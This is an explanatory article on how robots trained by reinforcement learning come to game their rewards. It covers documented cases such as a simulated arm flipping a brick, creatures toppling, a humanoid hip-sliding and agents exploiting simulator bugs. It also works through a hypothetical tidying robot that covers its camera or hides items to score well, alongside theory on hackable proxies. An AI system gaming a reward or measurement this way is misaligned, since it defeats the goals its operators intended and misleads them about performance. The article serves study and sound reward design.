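# Reward design and unintended behaviour in robots that learn by themselves

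## How does a robot learn from reward?

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which actions followed by more reward become more likely. A robot that learns this way begins with clumsy or random movements. A program scores them with a number, called the reward, and over thousands or millions of attempts the movements that scored well replace those that scored badly. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, distinguishes the method by two features in its opening chapter. The learner has to find good actions by trying them, because nobody tells it which to take, and an action may affect rewards that arrive much later.

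According to *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026), researchers have used the method on physical robots since the 1990s, at first for fairly simple tasks with few states and actions. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2024) credited the most notable real-world successes of robots that learn from reward to deep reinforcement learning, which stores the learned behaviour in a neural network (a program with many adjustable numbers). Most of those successes came in the five years before the survey.

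A robot's intended goal is what the people responsible for it want it to achieve, whether or not the reward captures it. Goals are often hard to measure, so engineers use a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in. To teach a robot to walk, for instance, researchers have rewarded it at each moment in proportion to its forward motion, an example from Sutton and Barto's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. Forward motion usually goes with walking, but a robot can also move forward by falling. Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, means gaining high reward in a way that fails the intended goal. Sutton and Barto warn, without using the term, that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture them even if it loses the game. Robots have behaved similarly, in simulation and on real hardware.

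### One pass through the loop

The same textbook chapter describes an office robot that collects empty drink cans and runs on a rechargeable battery. In each pass through the training loop, the robot's program first uses sensor readings to work out the state, which is the information it uses to choose an action. In this simplified example, the state is only whether the battery is high or low. The policy, the learned rule that turns what the robot senses into what it does, then gives each available action a probability. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, if the battery is low, go back to the charger. The program picks one of these actions at random, according to their probabilities, and the motors carry it out.

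After the robot acts, the reward function, a rule that is either written or learned, gives it a number for what it has just done. In this example, the robot gets +1 for each can, −3 if the battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it, and 0 the rest of the time. A learning algorithm uses these numbers to adjust the policy, raising the probability of actions that led to more reward. Then the robot senses again. Some algorithms adjust the policy after every step, and others wait for a batch of complete attempts. In both cases, it helps to choose actions partly at random, because a robot that always repeated the action it currently rates highest would never find a better one.

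A robot arm that picks up and places objects goes through the same loop in much smaller steps. Sutton and Barto suggest joint angles and velocities as the state, motor voltages as the actions, and a reward of +1 for each object placed, with a small deduction at every step for jerky motion.

The −3 for a flat battery discourages the robot from running flat but does not forbid it. Suppose that a search brings in two cans on average and a wait brings in one, and that a low battery lasts through a search nine times in ten. Searching on a low battery then earns 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5 on average, against 1 for waiting. If those are the only two choices, training will favour the search, and the robot will run flat on one low-battery search in ten, even though whoever set the −3 may have meant to rule that out.

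### Adding up the rewards

A single reward says little about whether a whole attempt went well, so the algorithm works with the return, the sum of rewards over the attempt. It usually counts later rewards for less, which engineers call discounting. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it in the standard way. For an attempt of n steps with rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, the return G is

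G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ

where γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1. At γ = 1 a late reward counts as much as an early one. At γ = 0 only the first reward counts. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, that is, the highest average over all the ways chance might make an attempt turn out.

A robot arm might place an object in three steps, reaching out with a jerk (−0.1), lifting the object smoothly (0) and setting it down in the right place (+1). With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the return is −0.1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.71. A gentler arm avoids the jerk but needs four steps, so its +1 is discounted to 0.9³ = 0.729, a slightly higher return. If γ is 0.5 instead, the jerky attempt scores −0.1 + 0.25 = 0.15 and the gentle one 0.5³ = 0.125, so training will push the arm towards jerking. An engineer who changes γ to speed up learning would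 then also change which behaviour counts as best, perhaps without noticing.

### Which action earned the reward?

The robot's learning algorithm receives a score without an explanation. If an arm makes 300 small movements and then gets +1, the algorithm has to work out how much each movement contributed. This is the credit assignment problem, which Pignatelli and colleagues trace to a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky. They write that feedback in most real problems is noisy and late and carries little information about causes, so it is hard to tell lucky outcomes from earned ones. In their example of a small maze, the first move alone determines whether the learner reaches the reward. The later moves are closer to the reward in time but don't affect whether the learner gets it.

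One simple family of algorithms does little to identify which movements led to success. Suppose a robot arm makes 50 attempts to grip an object, each consisting of 300 movements, and six succeed. The algorithm makes all 1,800 movements in the successful attempts slightly more likely and all 13,200 in the failures slightly less likely. If the arm happened to brush the table edge before each of its six successful grips, the algorithm reinforces the brushing as much as the gripping.

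Repetition corrects much of this. A movement that makes no difference appears in failures about as often as in successes, so over many attempts the pushes toward and away from it roughly cancel. But this only works if the attempts vary. Once nearly every attempt includes the brush against the table, the algorithm has few attempts without it for comparison, and the habit can persist if it doesn't reduce the reward. More refined methods train a value function, which predicts the return from a given state, and credit an action according to whether things went better or worse than predicted (the action's "advantage"). This improves the guess about causes, which is still based on a limited number of attempts.

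In this account, the robot need not want the reward or understand the task. Textbooks speak of an "agent" with a "goal", but Sutton and Barto note that engineers say "controller" instead of "agent", and explain that they chose their own terms because more people understand them. The reward is an input to the calculation that adjusts the policy. If the engineers end training and stop changing the policy, the robot keeps acting as before without any reward. Saying that a robot "tries" to raise its score is shorthand for saying that training made higher-scoring actions more probable.

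The textbook account also places the calculation of reward outside the agent, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. This is easy to arrange for a chess program. But a physical robot's arm is in the same room as the camera or switch that supplies the reward, so preventing the robot from influencing that device takes engineering work.

### Practising in a simulator

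Learning by trial and error takes many attempts. *FORCE* (2026), a paper on training robots with reward after they have learned from demonstrations, calls trial and error notoriously inefficient in its use of real-world attempts. If one attempt takes 30 seconds, including the time to put everything back in place, 100,000 attempts take about 35 days without a break. During that time, the early policies, which are the worst, move real motors near real objects. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) says most such training stays inside simulators because real-world data is scarce and the consequences of harmful actions are unbearable. A simulator is software that imitates the robot and its surroundings. It can run many copies of the robot at once and reset them instantly, and a simulated fall breaks nothing.

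The drawback appears when engineers move the policy to the real machine. The same survey sorts methods for dealing with this "sim-to-real gap" by the part of the loop they work on: state, action, transition (how the world responds to an action) or reward. Each can differ between simulation and reality. A simulated robot may read an object's exact position, while a real one has a blurred camera image. Real motors respond with a delay. Cloth, cables and rubber soles bend and slip in ways the software only approximates. To assign the reward, a simulator can check directly whether the cup stands on the shelf, but in a kitchen a sensor or person has to determine this and may get it wrong.

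A policy that depended on some detail of the simulator can therefore lose part of its skill when it is moved to a real robot. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* cites earlier work in which Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used learning algorithm, performed worse after the transfer. One common remedy is to vary friction, weights and delays at random during simulated training, so that the policy can't rely on any single setting. *Physical AI* (2026), a book-length survey from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, discusses this randomisation alongside later adaptation and training on a mixture of simulated and real data. None of these methods corrects a reward that measures the wrong thing, so a policy can transfer perfectly and still keep an unwanted behaviour it learned in simulation.

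### Copying people, then practising

Robots can also learn without any reward, by imitation. A person steers the robot by remote control while the system records what the cameras see and how the robot moves. Training then adjusts the policy until, given the same view, it produces the movement the person made. According to *FORCE*, developers typically give today's general-purpose robot models their first skills this way.

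Imitation has two well-known weaknesses. Errors compound, because a small slip puts the robot in a position that no demonstration covered, which makes its next movement worse. The robot can also at best match the demonstrations, a limit that *FORCE* calls the "imitation ceiling". Reward training can exceed that ceiling because it searches for movements no demonstrator showed. The same search creates the risk of reward hacking. A policy trained on reward may find a quicker way to fold a shirt, or a way to collect the reward without folding it properly. A policy trained purely by copying has no score to exploit, so its faults come mostly from its teachers, plus compounding errors.

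Developers now commonly train robots by copying first and by reward afterwards. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-documented example, a system built at the robotics company Physical Intelligence. The system's policy is a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. The developers first trained it on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many kinds of robot, then on demonstrations of one job, such as folding laundry or making espresso. The robots then practised the job, sometimes alone and sometimes watched by an expert who could take over the controls and correct a mistake.

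People judged each attempt a success or a failure, and the reward was based on that label. Each step gave a reward of −1, a successful ending added nothing, and a failed ending added a large penalty. Rewards were not discounted, so a fold that took 100 steps returned −100 and one that took 200 steps returned −200, which favoured speed. The penalty had to be large so that failing quickly would not score higher than succeeding slowly. If it were only 50, dropping the shirt after 10 steps would return −60, more than the slow, successful fold.

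When a robot gets only one label for several minutes of work, it is hard to tell which actions contributed to the result, a problem called credit assignment. Amin and colleagues handle this with a value function that predicts how many steps remain until success. They tag an action "positive" if it improves on the prediction by more than a set margin and "negative" otherwise, but they tag every human correction "positive". The policy trains on all of the recordings, good and bad, with their tags. When the robot is in use, the policy runs with the tag set to "positive".

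In the company's own tests, practice on the real robots more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour for espresso and for a varied load of laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model before it practised. In another experiment, Amin and colleagues worked with an earlier version of the policy that often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down. They tightened the rule so that a fold counted as a success only if the collar was centred and facing up and the robot finished within 200 seconds. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, without new demonstrations or corrections, the policy succeeded 97% of the time. The label matched what the developers wanted, but the same procedure would presumably have taught a collar-down fold just as thoroughly if the label had rewarded that.

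The method still needs people to label attempts, intervene and put the shirt back for the next try. Some later systems need less human work. *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026) also starts from a policy trained in advance, and uses a reward of 1 for success and 0 for anything else to avoid elaborate reward design. *CLIFT* (2026), a method for specialising Google's Gemini Robotics On-Device model to humanoid robots, uses a reward model, which is trained to score the robot's behaviour in place of a hand-written rule. Training starts with remote-controlled demonstrations. The reward model then scores the robot's attempts for progress, quality of execution and safety, and the developers retrain the policy on the demonstrations and the scored attempts, and repeat. Earlier, when the reward model itself is trained, human preferences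 determine which of several machine-generated scores it learns to reproduce.

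## What unwanted behaviours have robots learned?

In 2017, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, were teaching a simulated robot arm to pick up a red Lego brick and stack it on a blue one. With one version of the reward, the arm learned to turn the red brick upside down instead. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an overview of such cases from the same laboratory, explains that the developers had rewarded the arm for the height of the red brick's underside. Turning the brick over puts its underside on top, so the arm could collect the reward without gripping the brick or lining it up with the blue one.

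The original paper, *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017), gives a slightly different account. The researchers rewarded the arm for each stage of the job, because an arm moving at random would almost never stack a brick. The arm earned 0.125 for bringing its fingers to the brick, 0.25 for having the brick at least 3 cm above the table, and 1 for a finished stack. They assumed that a brick at that height had to be in the gripper. But while they were still designing the reward, they calculated the grasping reward from "the wrong reference point on the brick", and the arm flipped the brick to earn that reward. In this account the mistake was in the reward for grasping, whereas Krakovna and colleagues describe a faulty definition of the finished stack. Popov and colleagues do not say which point was wrong, and the detail that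 it was the underside comes from Krakovna and colleagues' later article.

The flipping almost certainly happened, since the system's developers reported it and included an example in a video. But they give it only part of a sentence and don't say how many training runs ended that way. It was also temporary, as their finished policies stacked the brick in 95.5% of 1,000 simulated trials from random starting positions, a result that Krakovna and colleagues leave out.

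### Moving without walking

A robot rewarded for moving forward may learn to fall, as simulated creatures did in experiments that Karl Sims published in 1994. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts, describes how Sims scored creatures made of blocks on their average speed over ten simulated seconds. He used an evolutionary algorithm, which copies the highest scorers with random changes, generation after generation. It searches differently from reinforcement learning, but both favour whatever scores well. Sims hoped the creatures would evolve limbs or snake-like wriggling, but they became tall, rigid towers that toppled over, and some somersaulted to travel further. To stop this, he had to let each creature settle before measuring its speed.

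Krakovna and colleagues mention another simulated robot, from a 2019 video, that was supposed to walk. Instead, it hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They attribute this to a flaw in the simulator.

Two better-documented cases come from researchers who were looking for unusual ways of moving. In a common simulated test, the program rewards a humanoid for forward speed and ends the attempt if its torso drops below a set height. The height rule saves computing time and keeps the thrashing after a fall from lowering the score of the good steps before it. *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (Batra, Fontaine and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that looks for many gaits at once. It sorts policies by how much of the time each foot touches the ground and searches for the fastest policy in every category. In one result, the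 humanoid jumps along with its left foot on the ground 30% of the time and its right foot 22%.

The researchers then removed the height rule to see what the algorithm would find. They had thought no policy could move the humanoid while its feet stayed off the ground. Without the rule, the humanoid fell over immediately and learned to push itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air. Its feet hardly touched the ground. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a newer collection of surprising results, includes the researchers' account.

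The reward for speed did not require walking. The height rule had excluded the alternatives, and once the researchers removed it, the robot could score well by sliding. It is less clear that this behaviour was unwanted, because the researchers had removed the rule out of curiosity and were collecting odd gaits. The account is first-hand, but it does not include speeds or the number of runs. Dharna and colleagues also write that the algorithm rewards new behaviour instead of success at the task, whereas in the 2023 paper, it searches for the fastest policy of each kind.

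In the other case, retold by Lehman and colleagues, Antoine Cully's team wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after damage, so they built up a stock of gaits in simulation for it to fall back on. They used an evolutionary algorithm to find the fastest gait for every combination of foot-contact times, and assumed that no gait would work for the combination in which no foot ever touches the ground. But the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows with its feet in the air. The scoring ignored the first few tenths of a second, so the robot's starting position did not count against it.

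This case is well documented, since Cully is one of the collection's authors and there is a video. Lehman and colleagues list the elbow-walking gait among valid solutions that nobody expected, separately from their cases of badly specified goals. The gait might even be useful for a robot with broken feet.

Dharna and colleagues compare the hip-sliding humanoid with the upside-down robot and conclude that "creativity, and even mischief, are the rule and not the exception". The comparison doesn't support such a general claim. Both teams had told their algorithms to find the fastest way of moving for every amount of foot contact, including none, so it's not surprising that both found a way to move without using the feet.

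### Robots that drove backwards

Researchers saw all of these behaviours in simulation, although Cully's team also tested a physical six-legged robot. A popular story about unwanted behaviour outside simulation involves a hobbyist's robot vacuum. In the usual version, the owner rewarded the robot for speed and penalised it whenever its bumper sensors registered a collision. The sensors were at the front, so the robot learned to drive backwards, which let it hit furniture without a penalty. The story seems to come from a social media post, not a paper. It is plausible and illustrates the problem well, but it is weak evidence that the events happened as described.

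Lehman and colleagues give a more reliable account of physical robots driving backwards. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici built simple robots with two wheels and two light sensors, and let an evolutionary algorithm set the connections between them. The robots learned to reach a light, but some did so in reverse, facing away from it. Others approached it in spinning curves. Spinning worked at high motor speeds, where the standard design failed, and was less likely to leave a robot stuck in a corner, though it looked wasteful.

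So an odd movement is not necessarily bad. Watson and Ficici's robots reached the light, as intended. The vacuum robot's owner presumably wanted fewer collisions but, if the story is true, only got fewer recorded ones.

### The Unitree G1 and the man it hit

In early 2026, a video spread online of a G1, a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree, losing its balance in front of a crowd in China. According to the technology news site Futurism, a man who appeared to be the robot's operator tried to catch it, but it thrashed its limbs as it hit the ground and gave him a bloody nose. The Greek newspaper report *Ρομπότ χτύπησε παιδί κατά τη διάρκεια επίδειξης* (Ta Nea, 2026) gives the G1's weight as about 32 kg and the torque of its joints as more than 100 newton metres, enough for a flailing leg to hurt someone.

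Eren Chen, who shared the video on 18 February, wrote that Unitree had trained the robot to do "whatever it takes to stand up after a fall", and that it kicked the man while trying to recover. If he is right, the reward function had an ordinary gap. Without a penalty for hitting people, the robot would earn the same reward for getting up whether or not someone was in the way. If the developers trained the recovery in a simulator without people in it, the robot could never have received such a penalty.

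But the video can't show what Unitree rewarded. Chen says he works for Booster Robotics, another robotics company, so he may know how developers train such machines, and he may also have an interest in criticising a competitor. Futurism finds his explanation plausible because other videos show that G1 robots often, though not always, thrash after a fall. The thrashing could also have a different cause. A policy trained only to walk or dance may produce wild movements when the robot is lying on the floor with someone's hands on it, because its training didn't include that situation. In that case the fault would lie in the range of situations covered in training, and a better reward for standing up would not fix it. Futurism's article contains no statement from Unitree that would help to decide between the two explanations.

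Another G1 incident suggests that injuries are not always evidence of bad training. In June 2026, Ta Nea reported that a G1 in Xinjiang had kicked a small child in the stomach without seriously injuring the child. Prada (2026) reports in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* that engineers said the robot was working "as intended". If so, the robot performed its kick correctly, and the mistake was to let a child stand within its reach.

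### Moving without being asked

Robots can also learn unwanted behaviour without any reward. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested what vision-language-action models do when they have no usable instruction. The researchers ran six trained models in one simulated kitchen, where a robot arm could do any of ten tasks, such as opening a drawer, turning on the stove or putting a bowl on a plate. Each model started from the same 200 object arrangements, and only the instruction changed. The robot counted as holding still if it completed no task, touched nothing and moved its arm by less than 5 cm.

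When given an empty instruction, none of the six models held still in any of 200 attempts. Five of them completed one of the kitchen tasks in 30.5% to 94.0% of attempts. π0.5, an earlier relative of the laundry-folding system π\*0.6, had the highest rate. The sixth model, SmolVLA, rarely completed anything, but it reached for the stove in almost every attempt. Each model tended towards one or two tasks, which stayed much the same whether the instruction was empty, "do something" or "xxx".

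The instruction influenced what the models did, but not whether they acted. When Jang and colleagues gave two versions of NVIDIA's GR00T model the instruction for a different task in the same kitchen, the models carried it out in 92% and 96% of attempts. When the instruction was impossible, such as "eat the cream cheese", both models still moved every time, and completed some other task in 61% and 73% of attempts.

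Jang and colleagues trace this to learning by imitation. Every demonstration begins with an instruction and ends when the task is done, and some developers also delete the moments when the robot stands still. The demonstrations therefore contain no example in which the right response is to wait, so the models learn to act on every input.

The researchers tried three remedies:

- They put the sentence "if no task is given do not move" in front of the instruction. It never made any model hold still, and three of the models completed more unrequested tasks than before. SmolVLA's success on genuine instructions fell from 75.5% to 1.0%.
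- They added a check that compares the model's first planned movements with those it would make for an empty instruction, and stops the arm if the two are nearly the same. This worked well for five models. For π0.5, it blocked 22% of genuine instructions and let through 34% of the attempts with "xxx".
- They trained a GR00T model further on examples in which the instruction was empty or meaningless and the correct response was to stay still. In 1,800 attempts with such inputs, the retrained models completed no task and almost never touched anything, but in two of three training runs the arm often drifted by 5 cm or more. Requests involving objects that weren't there still set the robot off every time.

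The experiment is carefully controlled, but it covers one kitchen layout in one simulator, with no dangerous task and no measurement of harm. *Spa-Bench* (2026) adds some evidence from real robots, including trials in which the robot should do nothing because the requested result already holds or the request refers to something that isn't there. Three models were each tested in 80 attempts across four kinds of such trial, and the robots correctly held back in only 20.0% to 23.8% of them. They held back in 80% to 85% of attempts when the requested number of objects was already in place, but in none when the instruction named an invalid position in a sequence or a state that no object was in.

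### What collections of cases can show

Most of what people know about reward hacking in robots comes from lists of examples. Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 by 2020 from earlier lists and other researchers' contributions. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists and chose 32 of the 90 submitted. Dharna and colleagues present 26, of which 16 are new accounts from the scientists involved and the rest come from interviews and publications. Many of the examples don't involve robots. For example, Dharna and colleagues include a boat-racing game and a program that turns aerial photographs into maps.

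Such lists are good evidence that reward hacking happens, since one well-documented case is enough. They can also show how it happens. Sims's creatures scored well by toppling, and when he changed the measurement so that toppling no longer earned a high score, other ways of moving evolved. This is a fair test of whether the measurement caused the toppling, and no one has equally good evidence for the G1.

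The 60 examples can't show how often robots learn unwanted behaviours, because nobody knows how many trained robots they come from and the compilers were looking for surprises. Lehman and colleagues call theirs a "greatest hits" collection. The lists also overlap, so adding up the totals would count some cases twice. For example, the robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object appears in both Krakovna's list and Dharna's.

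Anecdotes could overstate or understate how common these failures are. Entertaining failures get retold, which makes them seem common, but Lehman and colleagues point out that researchers usually fix such a problem and move on without publishing it. Dharna and colleagues write that most experienced developers expect most reward functions to have exploitable loopholes. This judgement deserves weight because it comes from people who train these systems, but their 26 anecdotes can't confirm it.

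To measure a rate, researchers would have to decide in advance which training runs to count and record all of them, including those where nothing interesting happened. Jang and colleagues did something like this for robots that move without being asked, so their percentages are meaningful, at least for that kitchen. None of the three collections does this for reward hacking. Even Popov and colleagues, who describe three ways in which their rewards for the brick-stacking arm went wrong, don't say how many versions they tried.

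## Why can the best-scoring behaviour be one nobody wanted?

Suppose that engineers want a household robot to put away five things lying on a living-room floor. Checking that each one is in its proper place is hard, so they use a camera on a shelf overlooking the room. The robot gets +2 for each item its camera no longer sees and loses 0.1 for every step, which discourages dawdling. Putting an item away takes ten steps and earns 2 − 1.0 = 1.0. Pushing it under the sofa takes three steps and earns 2 − 0.3 = 1.7. The robot can also throw a cloth over the camera, which takes one step and removes all five items from view. Without discounting, the returns are:

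| Behaviour | Steps | Return | Items put away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put everything in the cupboard | 50 | 10 − 5.0 = 5.0 | 5 |
| Push everything under the sofa | 15 | 10 − 1.5 = 8.5 | 0 |
| Cover the camera | 1 | 10 − 0.1 = 9.9 | 0 |

Each behaviour is correct according to the reward as written. The reward function has no term for cupboards, and an item is hidden from the camera whether it is under the sofa or on its proper shelf. The reward is the learning algorithm's only information about what the engineers want. If training ends with a cloth over the camera, the algorithm has found the highest-scoring of the three policies.

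Changing the numbers doesn't help much. With +20 per item instead of +2, the returns are 95, 98.5 and 99.9, in the same order and with the same gaps. Without the penalty per step, all three behaviours earn 10, so the reward doesn't favour the cupboard. Engineers could also penalise or forbid covering the camera, but the robot could still use the sofa.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) retells a well-known earlier version of this example. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues imagined a cleaning robot rewarded for not seeing any mess. Such a robot might close its cameras, or make new messes so it could clean them up.

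### Goodhart's law

When people tidy a room, things usually disappear from view because someone has put them away, so the camera seemed a reasonable choice. The measure fails once training searches for any way to make things disappear. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) attributes the idea to a 1975 paper on monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart.

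*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes a weak form of the problem, in which pushing the measure higher eventually stops helping, from a strong form, in which it makes the real outcome worse. Which form occurs depends on how large the measure's errors can get compared with real achievements. The tidying robot is an example of the strong form because actual tidying can't earn more than 5.0, so any policy that scores higher must be doing something else.

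### Three kinds of error

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts faulty proxies into three kinds. Its examples come from traffic, but all three kinds could affect a tidying robot.

- Wrong weights: the reward includes the right things but misjudges their relative importance. If the robot loses 0.1 per step and only 0.05 for each item it breaks, throwing a vase into the cupboard pays off as soon as it saves one step.
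- The wrong quantity: the reward measures something other than the goal, such as whether an item is out of view instead of whether it is put away. Pan and colleagues call this an "ontological" error.
- Too narrow a scope: the reward measures the right thing in only some of the places or times that matter. If the engineers check only the living room for clutter, the robot can pile everything in the hallway.

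The kinds overlap. One could also describe the space under the sofa as a place that the camera fails to cover.

To find out when such errors matter, Pan and colleagues used four simulated tasks: driving a few autonomous cars among human drivers, setting social distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and flying a plane along a river in the Atari game Riverraid. For each task they wrote a "true reward" to represent the intended goal, along with several faulty proxies, nine in all. They trained each policy on a proxy alone, then scored it on the true reward. They repeated this with neural networks of different sizes. Depending on the task, the largest had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many adjustable numbers as the smallest.

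With five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those cases it fell suddenly at a certain size, which the researchers call a phase transition. The true reward fell with three of the four proxies that used a wrong quantity, one of the four with wrong weights, and the only one with too narrow a scope. Nine hand-made cases are too few to show which kind of error is most dangerous.

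The clearest failure involved cars joining a highway. The goal was a short average journey time, but the networks were rewarded for a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge the autonomous car into the traffic, which slowed the cars around it slightly. Larger networks learned to stop it on the slip road, so the many cars on the highway no longer had to slow down. This raised the average speed, but the people in the stopped car never reached their destination.

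Longer training and finer control can also make an agent more capable. In Riverraid, longer training with one proxy raised both the proxy reward and the true reward at first, then lowered the true reward, although larger networks had caused no such drop. In traffic, finer control of the car's acceleration left the proxy reward about level and reduced the true reward. So more capable agents could score as high or higher on the proxy while doing worse at the intended goal, but with four of the nine proxies, the true reward didn't drop as the networks grew.

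Whether a behaviour counts as a failure also depends on whose goal the researchers take as the true one. In the diabetes task, Pan and colleagues treated the goal of a patient who needs the cheapest treatment as the true goal, and used health risk as the proxy. Larger networks gave more insulin, which lowered the risk but raised the cost. A patient with good insurance might prefer that result.

### What later work found

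These experiments are several years old, used small networks and involved no physical robots. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) reused three of the four tasks and added two. In one of the new tasks, a simulated robot waters tomatoes on a small grid. The proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. For the diabetes task, they made health the true goal and made the proxy emphasise saving insulin costs, the reverse of the earlier arrangement.

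For each task, they started with a sensible "base policy", such as a standard model of human driving, and checked that the proxy and the true reward rose and fell together under it. Then they trained policies on the proxy alone. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs for the four tasks that don't involve language models. Higher numbers are better, and each row has its own scale.

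| Task | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −930 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes | −72,600 | −599,000 | −43,400 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

In every task, the policy trained on the proxy got a lower true reward than the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as training a policy that does worse than the base policy on the true reward, using a proxy that correlates with the true reward under the base policy. By this definition, a tidying robot would be hacking its reward if it put away four items after copying people but none after training on the camera reward.

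Laidlaw and colleagues also found that the correlation between the two rewards broke down after training. Pan and colleagues had reported that it mostly stayed high, but they compared totals for whole attempts, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues compared individual moments. In both studies, a good correlation before training did not prevent unwanted behaviour.

### When is a proxy safe?

Skalse and colleagues asked when improving a proxy can never make the real result worse. Let J(π) be the expected return of a policy π. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

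J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

In words, changing from π to π′ improves the score and worsens the real result. For example, if the true reward is one point per item put away, changing from tidying to hiding raises the proxy return from 5.0 to 8.5 and lowers the true return from 5 to 0. If no such pair exists among the policies under consideration, the proxy and true rewards are unhackable.

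In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values all three equally. A reward of 1 for the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores more than cleaning the other two rooms. A reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom seems safe, since cleaning one room never scores more than cleaning two.

That safety disappears if the robot can act at random, as robots do in training. For example, one policy might always clean only the attic, while another cleans both the attic and the kitchen nine times in ten and otherwise does nothing. The first scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward, while the second averages 0.9 on the proxy and 1.8 on the true reward. Training could therefore raise the proxy score by moving the robot from the second policy to the first, which cleans fewer rooms on average.

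Skalse and colleagues proved that if a robot may choose its actions with any probabilities, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. A policy's return is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. Small changes to a policy can shift these frequencies in many directions, and unless the two rewards agree about all of these shifts, some change raises one return and lowers the other. Considering only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly predictable ones, does not avoid the problem. For a finite list of policies, however, there is almost always an unhackable proxy that doesn't just copy the true ranking.

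The theorem applies to real robots only loosely. It assumes a finite number of states and actions, whereas a robot arm moves continuously and its cameras show only part of its surroundings. The definition is also very strict, as its inventors concede. It counts a pair of policies even if training would never move from one to the other, and even if the loss is tiny. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that we can't tell whether a trained policy will be good or bad just from knowing that its reward is hackable.

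Nearly every proxy is hackable, so an engineer learns little from finding out that a particular one is. It matters more which policies the robot can reach. If the camera is on the ceiling and the sofa has no gap beneath it, the tidying robot can't cover the lens or hide items under the sofa. Putting them in the cupboard may then be the best policy left, even though the reward is unchanged and still hackable in theory.

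### When the simulator is wrong

A robot can also learn the wrong behaviour from a good reward if it practises in a faulty simulator. Suppose the engineers now give +2 only for items inside the cupboard, but the simulator lets objects pass through the closed cupboard door. In a real room, an item shoved at the door would bounce off it, but in the simulator, shoving the item through takes three steps and earns 1.7. Opening the door and placing the item inside still earns 1.0.

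Dharna and colleagues separate flaws in the reward from flaws in the learning environment because the two kinds need different repairs. They call the boundary fuzzy, though, since the reward and the environment together define the task. Pan and colleagues saw an example in the game Riverraid, where a proxy rewarded the plane for surviving without shooting. Some agents exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game's clock kept running.

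The problem has become more pressing as developers replace hand-written simulators with world models, which are neural networks trained to predict what happens after each action, often as video. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows a robot arm's grasp succeeding in the predicted video but failing in reality. An algorithm that learns from such videos reinforces movements that the world model wrongly predicts will succeed. Errors also build up because the model bases each prediction on its earlier ones, and because the policy gradually moves away from the behaviour in the model's training data.

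The researchers made two main changes to training. They started many of the imagined attempts close to the critical moments, so that errors had less time to accumulate, and they retrained the world model on new attempts by the improved policy. On three tasks with a real Franka arm, with 30 trials each, the average success rate rose from 51.1% before this training to 80.0% after it. WMPO, an earlier method that largely relies on its world model being accurate, reached 64.5%. On a less precise arm, the success rate was 15.5% before training, 28.9% with the new method and 18.9% with WMPO.

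Training in a flawed world model still helped on average. The gap between the methods is consistent with policies exploiting the model's errors, but doesn't prove that they do, because WMPO also uses a different video model. Other papers report the same difficulty. *HaWMPO* (2026) reduces the influence of imagined movements that look badly wrong, and *WoVR+* (2026), a successor to Jiang and colleagues' system, still lists false successes among the problems to solve.

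*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) extends the theory of hackable rewards to this case. It keeps the reward fixed and compares two versions of the world. A world model is exploitable if some policy π earns more than π′ in the real world and less in the model. The paper proves that whenever the robot may vary its action probabilities freely, every imperfect model is exploitable, apart from models that still rank all policies correctly and cases in which every policy earns the same. Even a finite list of policies gives no general guarantee here. (The paper also corrects Skalse and colleagues' result for finite lists, which needs an extra condition to exclude a rare special case.)

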